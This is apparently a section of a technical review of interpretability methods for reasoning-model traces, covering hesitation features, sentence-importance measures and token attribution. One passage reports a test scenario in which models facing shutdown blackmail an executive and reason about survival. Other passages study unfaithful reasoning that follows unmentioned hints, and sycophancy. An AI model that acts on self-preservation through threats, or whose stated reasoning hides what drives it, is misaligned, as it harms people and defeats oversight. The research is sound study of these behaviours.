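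To see what the adapters contribute, they also ran a control model that combined the distilled model's attention and embeddings with the base model's MLPs and had no adapters. The base model's top next token differed from the distilled model's at 39.2% of positions, and the control model's differed at 28.5%. With adapters, the figure was 13.6% for the sparsest version and 9.2% for the densest. Fine-tuning the MLPs without sparsity reduced the figure only slightly further, to 8.5%.

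The adapted models can also write whole traces, which is a harder test. Their responses were about as long as the distilled model's, from around 4,000 tokens on MATH-500 to 13,000 on AIME 2025, and they typically recovered 50–90% of the accuracy that fine-tuning had added. The control model averaged 1,237 tokens and showed little sign of reasoning. But the adapted models are less stable than the distilled model. The version Hu and colleagues went on to analyse, with 1.4 active features on average, broke down into repetitive text in 17.7% of its AIME responses, while the distilled model never did on that test.

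GPT-5-mini then classified a sample of 7,000 features based on the texts that activated them and the words they promoted. About 48% looked like ordinary language features, 37% concerned technical content in mathematics, science or code, and 8.6% concerned behaviours typical of reasoning models. Hu and colleagues take this as a rough sign that fine-tuning taught the model more about subject matter than about how to reason.

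That conclusion depends on counting features, which is a poor measure of their effect. In Hu and colleagues' own experiments, described below, 2.4% of the features account for more than half of the responses' length. The sample texts were also 71% mathematics, so a feature with a broader role could easily look mathematical.

### "Wait" after a correct answer

The main example is the first problem of AIME 2025, which asks for the sum of all bases $b > 9$ in which the number written 17 divides the number written 97. In base $b$ these numbers are $b + 7$ and $9b + 7$, and

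$$9b + 7 = 9(b + 7) - 56,$$

so $b + 7$ must divide 56. The possible values are 28 and 56, which give $b = 21$ and $b = 49$. After about 1,100 tokens, the adapted model states that the two bases are 21 and 49 and that their sum is 70, which is correct. Its most likely next token is "Wait".

In the graph for that token, the largest contributions come from what Hu and colleagues call hesitation output features, which directly promote backtracking words. Very few other adapter features feed into these. Some of their input comes from template features, which are active only on formatting tokens in the prompt, such as the marker that opens the user's turn. The rest comes from the tokens of the text, through the base model's layers. Earlier backtracking words also directly raise the probability of "Wait", which fits a base model's tendency to repeat patterns in its context. At the adapted model's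 average rate, a trace would contain about six instances of "wait" by this point. Since each of those appeared partly because of random sampling, a few chance draws early in a trace might make later hesitation more likely.

Hu and colleagues found no meaningful link from the answer 70 to "Wait", and no adapter features for checking or uncertainty. Graphs for "Wait" in the middle of the reasoning, and after a typo in the prompt, looked similar. Because a position never attends to later text, the template features have the same activations whether the model later writes 70 or 71. They can therefore mark the text as a reasoning trace but can't determine when "Wait" should appear.

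A distilled model like this one has probably learned to write "wait" by imitation, so it may hesitate out of habit. *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuning on reasoning traces introduced the word in 13 of 14 models whose bases hardly ever wrote it. Reinforcement learning from such bases left the word almost absent in 17 of 18 cases, even though accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 points.

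But the graph is weaker evidence of a habit than it looks. The adapters contain only what fine-tuning added, and the graph includes the base model's computation only in the links between nodes. If the base model's layers compute something like doubt, the graph will show a link from the text to a hesitation feature, but no node for the doubt. This is a serious possibility because Ward and colleagues found a backtracking direction in another base model, and Hu and colleagues regard their graph as consistent with that finding. The graph also wouldn't show a check that worked by changing attention, as in the example with tokens P and Q.

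The choice of example matters as well. The answer was right, so there was no error to detect. Kou and colleagues tested the response to errors directly. They gave models a series of correct steps, or the same steps with one arithmetic mistake, and recorded whether "wait" appeared in the next two sentences. In a version of OLMo-3 7B trained by reinforcement learning, it followed 73.7% of the passages with a mistake and 25.4% of those without. With $z$ as the function that converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, the standard measure of how well a signal separates two cases is

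$$d' = z(0.737) - z(0.254) = 0.63 + 0.66 = 1.29,$$

where zero would mean no separation. For a wider set of words that included "hmm" and "actually", $d'$ was already 0.82 in an OLMo-3 model that had gone through fine-tuning and preference training but not yet this reinforcement learning. Hesitation in these models does depend on whether the preceding step is wrong, so something in them must register the error. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B may be different. Comparing its graphs for the same passage with and without a mistake would be a better test than another graph of a correct answer.

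Models also use "Wait" in more than one way. *Oops, Wait* (2026) distinguishes between uses before and after a jump in the answer's probability. A "wait" before the jump tends to extend or reconsider the reasoning, while one after it tends to introduce a re-check. The "Wait" after 70 might be of the second kind. In *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025) found a small set of features, active just before the word, that make it more or less likely. Different features led the model to start again, recall something it knew, express uncertainty or double-check. A graph of one "Wait" may therefore be of little use in explaining another.

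### Removing and adding the hesitation features

Hu and colleagues then tested the two groups of features over whole responses. They classed 4,812 features as hesitation output features because "wait", "hmm", "but" or "alternatively" was among the ten tokens each promoted most. They classed another 811 as template features because at least 80% of each feature's strongest activations fell on the same formatting position. They removed these groups from the full set of adapters, or added them to the control model.

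| Model | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|
| All adapter features | 5.5 |
| Without hesitation output features | 1.5 |
| Without either group | 0.5 |
| Control model | near 0 |
| Control with template features | 0.2 |
| Control with hesitation output features | 1.5 |
| Control with both groups | 8.2 |

Removing both groups also cut the average response from 7,800 tokens to 3,500. Removing or adding even 50,000 random features had a smaller effect than doing the same with these 5,623.

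The researchers acknowledge that the removal results partly follow from how they selected the features, since they chose most of them for promoting hesitation words. The addition results are more informative. Adding the two groups separately raised the rate by 0.2 and 1.5, while adding them together raised it by 8.2, almost five times the sum. Neither group's selection rule required the groups to interact, so this result supports the link between them that appeared in the graph.

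Without the two groups, responses were less than half as long, and accuracy stayed the same on MATH-500, AMC 2023 and GPQA-Diamond. On AIME 2025, accuracy fell from 26% to 20%, which is about 18 fewer right answers out of 300, with ten attempts at each problem. That drop would be a little under two standard errors if the attempts were independent. It agrees with the steering results, where shorter reasoning usually did the most damage on hard problems, so hesitation probably has some use on those problems.

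These figures are for the adapted model. To test the original distilled model, Hu and colleagues added an adapter that cancels the same features at half strength, because full cancellation made the text incoherent. Responses again became shorter, and accuracy fell slightly.

The adapters don't explain changes to attention. Swapping the distilled model's attention and embeddings into the base model reduced disagreement about the next token from 39.2% to 28.5%, so fine-tuning changed something important outside the MLPs. The control model shows that these changes alone don't produce long reasoning, but they might still be necessary for it. The reverse swap, combining the distilled model's MLPs with the base model's attention, could test this.

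A graph also includes only active features, so it can show what promoted "Wait" after 70, but not which inactive features would have let the model finish there. Explaining why the model eventually stops would require at least one more graph, for the token that closes the reasoning.

### Judging a step by its graph

Detecting a wrong step may not require understanding its graph in detail. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) built a graph for each step of a solution and trained a classifier to predict whether the step was correct from summary statistics of the graph. These included the number of active features, their activations and influence, the uncertainty of the output and the density of the links. They used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an ordinary chat model, because the search and backtracking of reasoning models can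 obscure what happens in a single step.

The method was tested on Boolean expressions, arithmetic expressions, and GSM8K. The table gives AUROC, and its last row shows the best of ten other methods, which used output probabilities or activations.

| Trained on | Boolean | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| Arithmetic | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.57 |
| GSM8K | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
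| All three | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| Best other method | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.63 |

The classifier beat every alternative on the task it was trained for, but it transferred badly. After training on GSM8K, it did worse than guessing on the Boolean task, and vice versa. Zhao and colleagues conclude that different kinds of error leave different patterns in the graph. Training on all three tasks mostly fixed this for those tasks, but a long trace mixes algebra, arithmetic, case analysis and checking, and nobody could label examples of every kind of step.

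The comparison with other methods may overstate the graphs' advantage. The two probes scored only 0.53 to 0.56, far below the correctness probes described earlier. Their input was an average over the whole step, which can dilute a brief signal, although a probe on the last token did slightly worse. The pattern of connections also contributed less than one would expect from the method's name. Removing the connection statistics lowered AUROC for arithmetic only from 0.925 to 0.909, while removing the activations and influence of individual features lowered it to 0.883.

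The classifier also raises many false alarms when errors are rare. Only 0.2% of the Boolean steps were wrong, and the classifier had to flag 79% of the correct steps to catch 95% of the wrong ones. In 100,000 steps, it would find 190 of the 200 errors and raise about 79,000 false alarms.

Unlike a probe's score, an attribution graph can help locate a feature to repair. In one case, the model had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It correctly computed 5 + 9 = 14, then multiplied by 7 too early and got 98. The classifier flagged the step, and the researchers used the graph to find a very active feature in the last layer that was associated with multiplication. When they set this feature to zero, the model wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and reached the correct answer, 147. They corrected another error by strengthening a feature that was too weak. These two repairs show that such features can cause mistakes,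 but not how often a graph would identify the right one.

Zhao and colleagues consider their method too computationally demanding for practical use. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, found that it ran out of memory on two of their four datasets (a later section covers these demands). Their version traces only a few tokens per sentence, selecting those where the model was uncertain and where a replacement changed what followed. It compares the resulting graphs with the model's activations for the written sentences, and treats a large mismatch as a sign that the text doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. On the same Llama model, its classifications matched human labels for 69–78% of traces. People assigned those labels by judging observable signs of unfaithfulness, so agreement with them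 doesn't establish that the graphs captured the model's actual reasoning. Transfer between datasets was again weakest when one of them was the mathematics dataset.

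## Which sentences change the answer

An attribution graph explains one token. To find which parts of a whole trace led to the answer, researchers can also remove, replace or hide a sentence and measure what changes. Bogdan and colleagues use the term "thought anchors" for sentences with an outsized influence on what follows. Which sentences qualify depends a good deal on how researchers measure influence.

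### Three ways to measure importance

A researcher measures a sentence's forced-answer importance by interrupting the trace just before the sentence and again just after it. At each point, the researcher appends "Therefore, the final answer is" with an open answer box and samples 100 answers. The sentence's score is the difference between the two answer distributions. Scalena and colleagues used a version of this technique to locate the commitment boundary.

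A forced answer doesn't give the model time to use what it has just written. Counterfactual importance therefore lets it finish. The model writes 100 rollouts that continue from sentence $S_i$, and 100 that start just before it, each with its own replacement sentence $T_i$. Some replacements only reword the original, so the comparison keeps those with a different meaning:

$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\text{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A \mid S_i)\,\big], \qquad D_{\text{KL}}[p\,\|\,q] = \sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

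Here $A'$ is the final answer with a replacement and $A$ is the final answer with the original sentence. If the model is right half the time with a replacement and 90% of the time with the original, the score is 0.51. It is also 0.51 if the original lowers accuracy to 10%, because the measure ignores whether the sentence raises or lowers accuracy. Bogdan and colleagues compare the meaning of the two sentences by converting them to vectors with a small language model, and count them as different if their cosine similarity is below 0.8. That threshold was the median similarity for all pairs in the data, so half of the replacements count as different regardless of their meaning.

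Attention suppression measures a sentence's direct effect on later sentences. The researcher runs the finished trace through the model while blocking all attention to one sentence in every layer and head, and records how much the predictions for each later token change. This method doesn't require generating new text, but it puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use.

Bogdan and colleagues applied all three measures to R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, using one correct and one incorrect trace for each of the ten problems described earlier. They left out the rest of a trace once more than 98% of rollouts gave the same answer.

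### The turn at sentence 13

One problem is to find how many digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has in binary. The correct answer is 19. Each hexadecimal digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the obvious calculation is 5 × 4 = 20, but the leading 6 is 0110 in binary, and the zero at the front doesn't count.

The model arrives at 20 in sentence 8 (counting from zero), and accuracy over the rollouts declines steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12. Accuracy then jumps at sentence 13, where the model proposes converting the number to decimal. Over the next 20 sentences, the model does the conversion and gets 419,430. In sentence 41, it concludes that the number has 19 binary digits, because 419,430 lies between $2^{18}$ (262,144) and $2^{19}$ (524,288). It points out the conflict with its earlier answer, repeats the arithmetic, and in sentence 66 suggests the right explanation, that leading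 zeros don't count.

Forcing an answer right after sentence 13 misses this turn, because the proposed calculation hasn't been done yet and the only answer in the text is still 20. The forced-answer measure would attribute the change to the later arithmetic, which follows almost automatically from the decision to convert.

The paper lists five alternatives the model wrote in place of sentence 13. Two led to the correct answer, and one of those, "Let me try converting the number to decimal first", restates sentence 13. Without the filter for meaning, such rollouts would make the original sentence look less important than it is. Another alternative led to a wrong answer even though it began with the crucial fact that the first digit is 0110 in binary.

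Attention suppression links sentences that are much further apart. Blocking attention to sentence 12, where the model decides to check its answer, had a strong effect on the sentence restating that the answer is 19 and on the explanation in sentence 66. Bogdan and colleagues describe this as a tentative circuit, in which two conflicting conclusions prompt the model to resolve the conflict. Their reading is sensible, but 74 sentences have about 2,700 possible links, and a reader who already knows how the reasoning goes will find some that fit.

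### Planning or calculation

Across the 20 traces, calculations had the highest forced-answer importance, but sentences that make a plan or express uncertainty (including backtracking) had higher counterfactual importance than calculations and recalled facts. R1-Distill-Llama-8B showed the same pattern on the same ten problems.

Noise probably doesn't explain the difference. KL divergence can't be negative, so random variation pushes the estimate up. With two equally likely answers and 100 rollouts on each side, a sentence with no effect would score about 0.01 on average, or about 0.055 with only ten usable replacements. Calculations have fewer replacements that differ in meaning than plans do, because there are few ways to continue "6 × 65536 =". Noise should therefore inflate the scores of calculations more than those of plans, but calculations still scored lower.

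Position is harder to rule out as an explanation, because plans tend to come early, when the answer is still open, and a sentence can't change much once the answer is nearly settled. The sample is also small, with twenty traces containing about 2,900 sentences but covering only ten problems, all chosen because the model's answers varied.

A much larger test only partly agrees. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, resampled 1,800 responses from each of three small Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode switched off, and a smaller set from the 1.7B model with it on. They divided the text at blank lines and drew 50 rollouts per step. Their measure, borrowed from reinforcement learning, is the step's advantage:

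$$A(s, a) = P(\text{original answer} \mid s, a) - P(\text{original answer} \mid s),$$

where $s$ is the text so far and $a$ the new step. Unlike KL divergence, it has a sign, and it ignores shifts among answers that the model didn't end up giving.

Testing each step separately would produce many false positives. In a trace of 144 sentences where none affects the answer, a 5% significance test would flag about seven. Du and colleagues instead model the probability of the answer as a series of flat stretches separated by jumps, and call a step consequential if they are at least 95% sure that the jump at that step exceeds ten percentage points. In the 1.7B model without reasoning mode, about 2% of steps qualified, and the share was even lower with reasoning mode on.

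When the reasoning model answered correctly, steps that managed uncertainty and steps that calculated were most often consequential. When it answered incorrectly, the statement of the final answer ranked first. This supports the other study's finding that managing uncertainty is important, but not its low ranking of calculation. The two studies differ in model, unit and threshold, and Du and colleagues didn't filter replacements by meaning, so it's hard to say which difference matters. It isn't safe to assume that planning matters most in reasoning models generally.

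### Receiver heads

Resampling treats the model as a black box. Bogdan and colleagues also looked for signs of important sentences in its attention. For each head, they averaged the attention weights between tokens to get weights between sentences. They then calculated how much attention each sentence receives from sentences at least four places later. This gives one number $x$ per sentence, and the kurtosis of these numbers measures whether a few sentences stand out:

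$$\text{kurtosis} = \frac{\text{mean}\,(x - \bar{x})^4}{\big(\text{mean}\,(x - \bar{x})^2\big)^2}$$

Suppose a trace has 100 sentences, and each gets either a high or a low amount of attention, with the same two amounts used throughout. If 50 sentences get the high amount, the kurtosis is 1. If 10 do, it is about 8, and if only one does, it is 98. Heads with high kurtosis are called receiver heads, and the sentences they attend to most are called broadcasting sentences.

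Some heads play this role fairly consistently. Their kurtosis on half of the problems correlated at 0.67 with their kurtosis on the other half. The 16 heads with the highest kurtosis also tended to attend to the same sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60, but the correlation was already 0.45 for randomly chosen heads.

Plans, expressions of uncertainty and self-checks received the most attention through these heads, and calculations received very little. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) applied the same scores to R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and also found many plans and reflective remarks among the highest-scoring sentences. Self-checks had low counterfactual importance, however, so a model can attend to a sentence such as "Let me verify" without that sentence having much effect on the answer.

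Bogdan and colleagues tested whether receiver heads matter by disabling them on 32 problems, where the intact model was 64.1% accurate. Disabling 128 of the 1,920 heads had no significant effect. Disabling 512 lowered accuracy to 27.7%, compared with 37.3% when they disabled other heads in the same layers. The difference is statistically significant, but it appears only when more than a quarter of the model's heads are disabled. Through these heads, the 14B model also gave the top sentences up to 1.8 times as much attention as its base model did. The Llama model showed no such difference.

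A sentence's position affects its score here too. Attention weights sum to one, so in a longer text each broadcasting sentence gets a smaller share, which lowers the scores of late sentences. But sentences attend more to nearby text, and a late sentence is close to everything that follows it, which raises its score. Bogdan and colleagues found no sign that these effects invalidate their results, but their only correction was to skip the nearest sentences.

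The three methods agree only weakly. The rank correlation was 0.20 between attention suppression and resampling, 0.22 between receiver-head scores and resampling, and 0.19 between receiver-head scores and suppression. Suppression and resampling agreed better for sentences fewer than five places apart, at 0.34. Some disagreement is expected because resampling is noisy and includes indirect effects that suppression leaves out. Still, correlations of about 0.2 are weak support for the view, presented in slides by Macar and colleagues, that the black-box and white-box methods converge on the same sentences. All three correlations concern effects on later sentences, so they don't establish that attention can identify the sentences that change the answer.

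### Sentences that come back

Macar and colleagues use resilience to measure how persistently a model restates a sentence's idea after they remove the sentence. They resample from the sentence's position and search the new continuation for a close match. If they find one, they resample from the match's position, and they repeat this until no match appears. The number of rounds is the sentence's resilience. They also compute a stricter score, counterfactual++ importance, by comparing the original only with rollouts in which the idea never reappears.

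Macar and colleagues used both scores on a well-known test scenario. An AI assistant reads company emails and learns that it will be wiped at 5 p.m. and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Many models threaten to expose him. The researchers took 20 such traces from each of four reasoning models, including a later version of DeepSeek-R1, and drew 100 rollouts per sentence.

Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", disappeared after one to four rounds, fewer than any other kind. Their counterfactual++ importance was only 0.001 to 0.003, lower than that of plans. For a decision at even odds, a score of 0.002 corresponds to a shift of about three percentage points. Macar and colleagues suggest that talk of survival is a rationalization and doesn't drive the blackmail, though they call this a null finding, not proof.

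The caution is justified because the emails about the shutdown stay in the prompt, so deleting a sentence about survival doesn't remove what led the model to write it. The high score for plans also comes partly from how it is calculated. A rollout in which the model never plans blackmail will rarely end in blackmail, so keeping only those rollouts makes planning look decisive. The original counterfactual score doesn't have this problem, and it was roughly the same for every kind of sentence.

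Error correction can also fail without this showing in the importance scores. In one trace from Bogdan and colleagues, the model has to find how many more 4s than 8s appear in the page numbers from 1 to 488. It counts 48 fours in the units place instead of 49, and gets 89 instead of 90. The sentence "Wait, that seems quite a large difference" made each of five later checking sentences 25 to 32 percentage points more likely. In one of them, the model rechecks the fours in the hundreds place, which it had counted correctly. That check made the sentence stating the final answer 41 points more likely.

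### When no single sentence matters

Resampling works less well when several lines of reasoning support an answer. Du and colleagues give the example of a strong model evaluating a logical expression. The model gets the right answer from any point in the trace, so every step has an advantage of zero, even the steps the solution needs. They argue that zero is the right score because the step adds nothing to what one could already predict. That is fair, but it means the score doesn't distinguish necessary steps from useless ones.

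Correct answers seem especially unlikely to depend on a single sentence. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) compared traces in which a model gave in to a user's wrong suggestion with traces in which it answered correctly. At least one sentence exceeded a high importance threshold in 87% of the sycophantic traces, compared with 13% of the correct ones. Intermediate guesses can also be predictable. Scalena and colleagues found that two gpt-oss-20b traces of the same MATH-500 problem shared most of their intermediate guesses, with a median overlap of 0.71 (1 means identical sets).

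The problem may grow as models improve. In Du and colleagues' comparison using Qwen3-1.7B, turning on reasoning mode raised the share of responses already likely at the first step to end correctly from 24% to 61%. Resampling can better explain why a model's answers vary on a hard problem than why it reliably solves an easier one.

### Replacing a sentence

A researcher can also insert a sentence and see whether it changes what the model does next. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns and similar thoughts. They wrote some of these themselves, copied some from other traces, and got the rest by resampling at the insertion point and keeping a sentence with the intended meaning. The table gives the share of insertions after which the model carried on as before.

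| Source of the sentence | Blackmail | Whistleblowing | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the researchers | 24.5% | 14.0% | 9.2% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 25.7% | 24.2% |
| Same model, different trace | 27.6% | 17.8% | 22.5% |
| Resampled at that point | 11.4% | 7.1% | 32.3% |

In the two decision scenarios, the model ignored resampled sentences least often, and some of them eliminated blackmail altogether. Macar and colleagues conclude that hand-written edits understate how much the text matters. In mathematics the order was reversed, and the model ignored hand-written sentences least often. They suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context. Content may also matter, because a resampled doubt usually concerns something specific in the trace, while a hand-written one such as "Actually, I'm not sure about this" could go anywhere. The comparison therefore doesn't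 separate the effect of a sentence's source from the effect of its content.

### Small pushes that add up

Sometimes the influence is spread over the whole trace. Macar and colleagues gave R1-Distill-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a professor's opinion, that pointed to a wrong answer. They took 40 traces in which the model followed the hint without mentioning it. Then they removed the hint from the prompt, pasted in the first $i$ sentences of the trace, and had the model complete the trace 100 times.

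As Macar and colleagues pasted in more of the trace, the model gave the hinted answer more often, and the rate usually rose gradually instead of jumping at one sentence. The model also wrote "Wait" 30% less often when given a hint. They call this nudged reasoning, in which no sentence is a lie but many small choices favor the hinted answer.

Du and colleagues found something different when they left the hint in place. They gave Qwen3-1.7B moral dilemmas in reasoning mode and told it what an expert supposedly thought. The share of responses with at least one consequential step fell from 58% without the hint to 15% with it. In their example, the hint settles the answer before the reasoning starts. The results are compatible, since pasting a trace into a prompt without the hint measures the effect the text can have on its own. A ten-point threshold would also miss a slow drift of two points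 per sentence.

Researchers can measure small effects by pooling many traces. In the job-candidate experiment mentioned earlier, Macar and colleagues sampled 500 traces per résumé and name, resampled only once from each sentence, and grouped similar sentences. Restating that "the question is whether to interview" made Qwen3-8B more likely to say yes for all eight résumés, by 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points. Noting that one candidate was bilingual in English and Spanish lowered the rate of yes answers by 5.9 points.

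The smaller effects are less trustworthy. "The candidate is John Smith" appears to lower the rate by 2.6 points for one résumé and raise it by 1.5 for another, though it contains no information about the candidate's merits. The paper reports that calling someone overqualified makes a no more likely, but "So maybe he's overqualified" has one of the most positive effects for four of the eight résumés.

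The same experiment compared Black female and White male names. Differences in which sentences appeared accounted for an average of 77.5% of the name's effect on the decision. This figure comes from a regression rather than resampling, so it shows that most of the bias is associated with which sentences appear, but not that those sentences cause it.

### Finding important sentences without resampling

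Resampling every sentence takes a lot of compute (calculated in a later section). The obvious alternative is to read the trace, but this is a poor way to find the steps that change the answer. Du and colleagues describe two steps from a geometry problem that both begin "Alternatively, maybe" and look for an error. One left the probability of the final answer unchanged, and the other raised it from 52% to 94%. The best language model they asked to spot consequential steps scored about one-ninth of the maximum that noise in the labels allows. Models trained for the task reached roughly half that maximum on incorrect responses, but only 10–20% of it on correct ones.

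Activations may contain more information about which steps matter. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) defined a step as important if the model can't reach the correct answer without it. They truncated each trace where the answer first becomes available, removed sentences that only state the answer, and then deleted steps one by one while the model could still answer correctly. Using gradients to choose which steps to delete first reduced traces to 18–31% of their steps. Deleting steps in random order did slightly worse in nine of ten comparisons, and following a language model's ranking did worse than random in all ten.

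A probe on the activations then separated important from removable steps with at least 80% accuracy, before the model had written anything that depended on them. A language model given the same text reached at most 60%. This gap somewhat overstates the probe's advantage, because its labels came from the gradient method and Nikankin and colleagues left out the borderline steps. The probe's predictions were only weakly related to a step's position or category, which is another reason to doubt that planning sentences are especially important under every definition of importance.

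AttriCoT, the single-trace method from Wei and colleagues, usually treats each paragraph as a unit and counts parts of the question as units too. The method deletes one unit at a time, runs the model once on what is left, and records the average log-probability of the tokens in each later unit. It then fits a linear model for each unit $y_t$:

$$\log P(y_t) \approx \gamma_t + \sum_{s} \alpha_{s,t}\,\mathbb{I}(x_s) + \sum_{\tau < t} \beta_{\tau,t}\,\mathbb{I}(y_\tau)$$

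The indicator $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if a unit is present and 0 if it is deleted. The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the importance scores for parts of the question and of the trace. With $S$ units in the question and $T$ in the output, the method takes $S + T$ runs, without generating new text. A question of 10 units and an output of 90 therefore need 100 runs. When the method deletes only one unit at a time, each coefficient is the drop in log-probability that the deletion causes.

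Wei and colleagues compared methods by deleting the units each one ranked highest and measuring how far the log-probability of the target fell. On GSM8K with R1-Distill-Llama-8B, AttriCoT scored 231 and a version of attention suppression scored 196. On logic puzzles with Qwen3-8B, the two scores were nearly equal. The test suits AttriCoT because it scores methods on the same quantity that AttriCoT measures.

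This approach also fails when sentences are redundant. In the 66666 trace, sentences 33 and 60 both state that the number equals 419,430, and sentence 62 uses that value. Deleting either statement may change little because the other remains, so both would get low scores. Wei and colleagues also tried deleting pairs, which doubled the number of runs and improved the results only slightly. A linear model cannot represent the fact that either of two sentences would be enough.

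Like other methods that analyze a finished trace, AttriCoT can't detect the change in the model's answer at sentence 13, because it never generates the alternative traces in which the model answered 20.

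## Following influence from token to token through a finished trace

Researchers can use attribution methods to investigate which parts of a question an answer drew on, without generating new text. These methods score each earlier token by its influence on a chosen token or passage. The question influences the answer directly when the model attends to the question while generating the answer, and indirectly when the question affects an intermediate result that the model then uses to produce the answer.

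### Direct scores and summed paths

One example is a chain of three tokens: a number in the question, an intermediate result and the answer. A method might assign the following shares of influence, with the rest going to other tokens, such as the instructions.

| Influence on | From the question | From the intermediate result |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate result | 0.80 | – |
| Answer | 0.05 | 0.90 |

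The question's direct score for the answer is only 0.05. But the question also accounts for 0.80 of the intermediate result, which accounts for 0.90 of the answer. This indirect path adds 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72, so the question's total share is 0.77.

For a whole trace, *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* adds up influence along paths of every length, using the same matrix sum used to prune attribution graphs but with tokens in place of features. To keep the shares positive and summing to one, the method discards negative influences, so a token that made the answer less likely scores zero.

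The paper tested the method on arithmetic word problems with irrelevant sentences mixed in. It counted a relevant sentence as found if its share was within 50% of an equal split. With one base method on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model, summing the paths raised the proportion of relevant sentences found from 19% to 44%. With gradient-based scores, the improvement was smaller, and on some models there was none. The measure is questionable because the sentences of a problem need not matter equally.

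Influence can also arrive along many weak paths. *Tracing the Evidence* describes a model that reasons about a picture in which an officer's cap is important evidence. Of the picture's 176 patches, the cap ranked 164th by direct influence, 51st by its strongest single path and 2nd by the sum of all its paths. This is only one example, but following only the strongest links would have missed the cap.

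### FlashTrace and the number of hops

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, examined how reasoning affects direct scores on one retrieval problem that Qwen3-8B solved both with and without reasoning. As the reasoning got longer, its share of the attribution rose from about 80% to over 90%, and the proportion of relevant prompt tokens ranked in the top tenth fell from 26% to below 10%.

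Their method, FlashTrace, first scores the whole answer at once. In an attention head, source token $j$ sends token $i$ a vector $v_j$ multiplied by the attention weight $\alpha_{ij}$. The total that it sends to a span $S$ is therefore

$$\sum_{i \in S} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j = v_j \sum_{i \in S} \alpha_{ij},$$

and the method needs to compute $v_j$ only once, however long the span is. For a span of 5,000 tokens, FlashTrace took under 20 seconds, and the fastest alternative took over 38 minutes. (A later section covers costs, including methods that trace only a few attention links.) If $Y$ is the span's summed vector and $Z$ is the contribution of one source, the source's score is

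$$\max\big(0,\; \|Y\|_1 - \|Y - Z\|_1\big),$$

which measures how much $Y$ would shrink without $Z$.

FlashTrace then makes a second pass, called a hop. It takes the scores that fell on reasoning tokens, uses them as weights, and traces the weighted reasoning back to the prompt. If $w^{(k)}$ holds the prompt tokens' scores after hop $k$, and $\rho_k$ is the share that went to reasoning tokens, the final scores are

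$$w^{(0)} + \rho_0\, w^{(1)} + \rho_0\rho_1\, w^{(2)} + \dots$$

Pan and colleagues stop after one hop, which is enough for the three-token chain, where it gives 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.77. But if there is a second intermediate result between the first one and the answer, and it takes 0.90 of its influence from the first and 0.05 from the question, the question's share over all paths is 0.743, of which one hop recovers only 0.095. One hop may still be adequate for many real traces, since models often restate parts of the question as they go.

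The evidence that FlashTrace finds the right tokens comes mostly from RULER, a benchmark of synthetic tasks. Its variable-tracking task hides a series of assignments in filler text, such as one variable set to a number and a second set equal to the first. In prompts of 1,024 tokens, FlashTrace ranked 51–76% of the relevant tokens in its top tenth, compared with 14–25% for information flow routes, the direct method it builds on.

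This advantage depends on which tokens are ranked. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison but ranked only the tokens in the body of the passage. On the two tasks where it also used the top tenth of tokens, the direct method found 81% and 70% of the relevant tokens, while FlashTrace with three hops found 72% and 68%. The direct method had probably been giving its highest scores to tokens outside the passage, such as those in the question. That is a weakness in a tool for finding evidence, but filtering out those tokens fixes it without any tracing.

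Like an attribution graph, FlashTrace takes the attention weights as given and can't explain them. Pan and colleagues also report that it can leave some of the evidence out of the top ranks when that evidence is spread thinly over many tokens, and that it can give formatting tokens more credit than they deserve.

### DeltaTrace and signed scores

DeltaTrace does account for changes in attention. Liang and colleagues run the same response through the model twice, once with the original prompt and once with all the prompt tokens under study replaced by the end-of-text token. They then divide the difference in the response's log-probability among those tokens, so that the scores $A_i$ add up exactly:

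$$\sum_i A_i = \log P(y \mid x) - \log P(y \mid x_{\text{masked}})$$

A gradient would divide the difference incorrectly, because it describes the effect of tiny changes and masking is a large one. For example, if a head's attention weight on a token rises from 0.1 with the masked prompt to 0.9 with the original, and the value it reads there rises from 0 to 1, the head's output rises from 0 to 0.9. A gradient at the original prompt multiplies each change by the other quantity's original value, which gives a rise of 0.9 × 1 + 1 × 0.8 = 1.7. DeltaTrace multiplies each change by the other quantity's average over the two runs, which gives the correct rise of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. DeltaTrace applies rules of this kind to every operation, working backwards from the response to the prompt.

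A positive score means that a token made the response more likely, and a negative score means less likely. Researchers can add up the scores in a sentence or passage. Repeated evidence is a problem for methods such as AttriCoT that delete one part at a time. DeltaTrace helps with this by masking everything together, which removes all the copies, and then distributing the full effect among the tokens. How it divides that effect is partly a convention, since other averaging rules would also give scores with the correct total.

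The method computes attention in small blocks, so its extra memory grows only in proportion to the length of the text. The arithmetic still grows with the square of the length.

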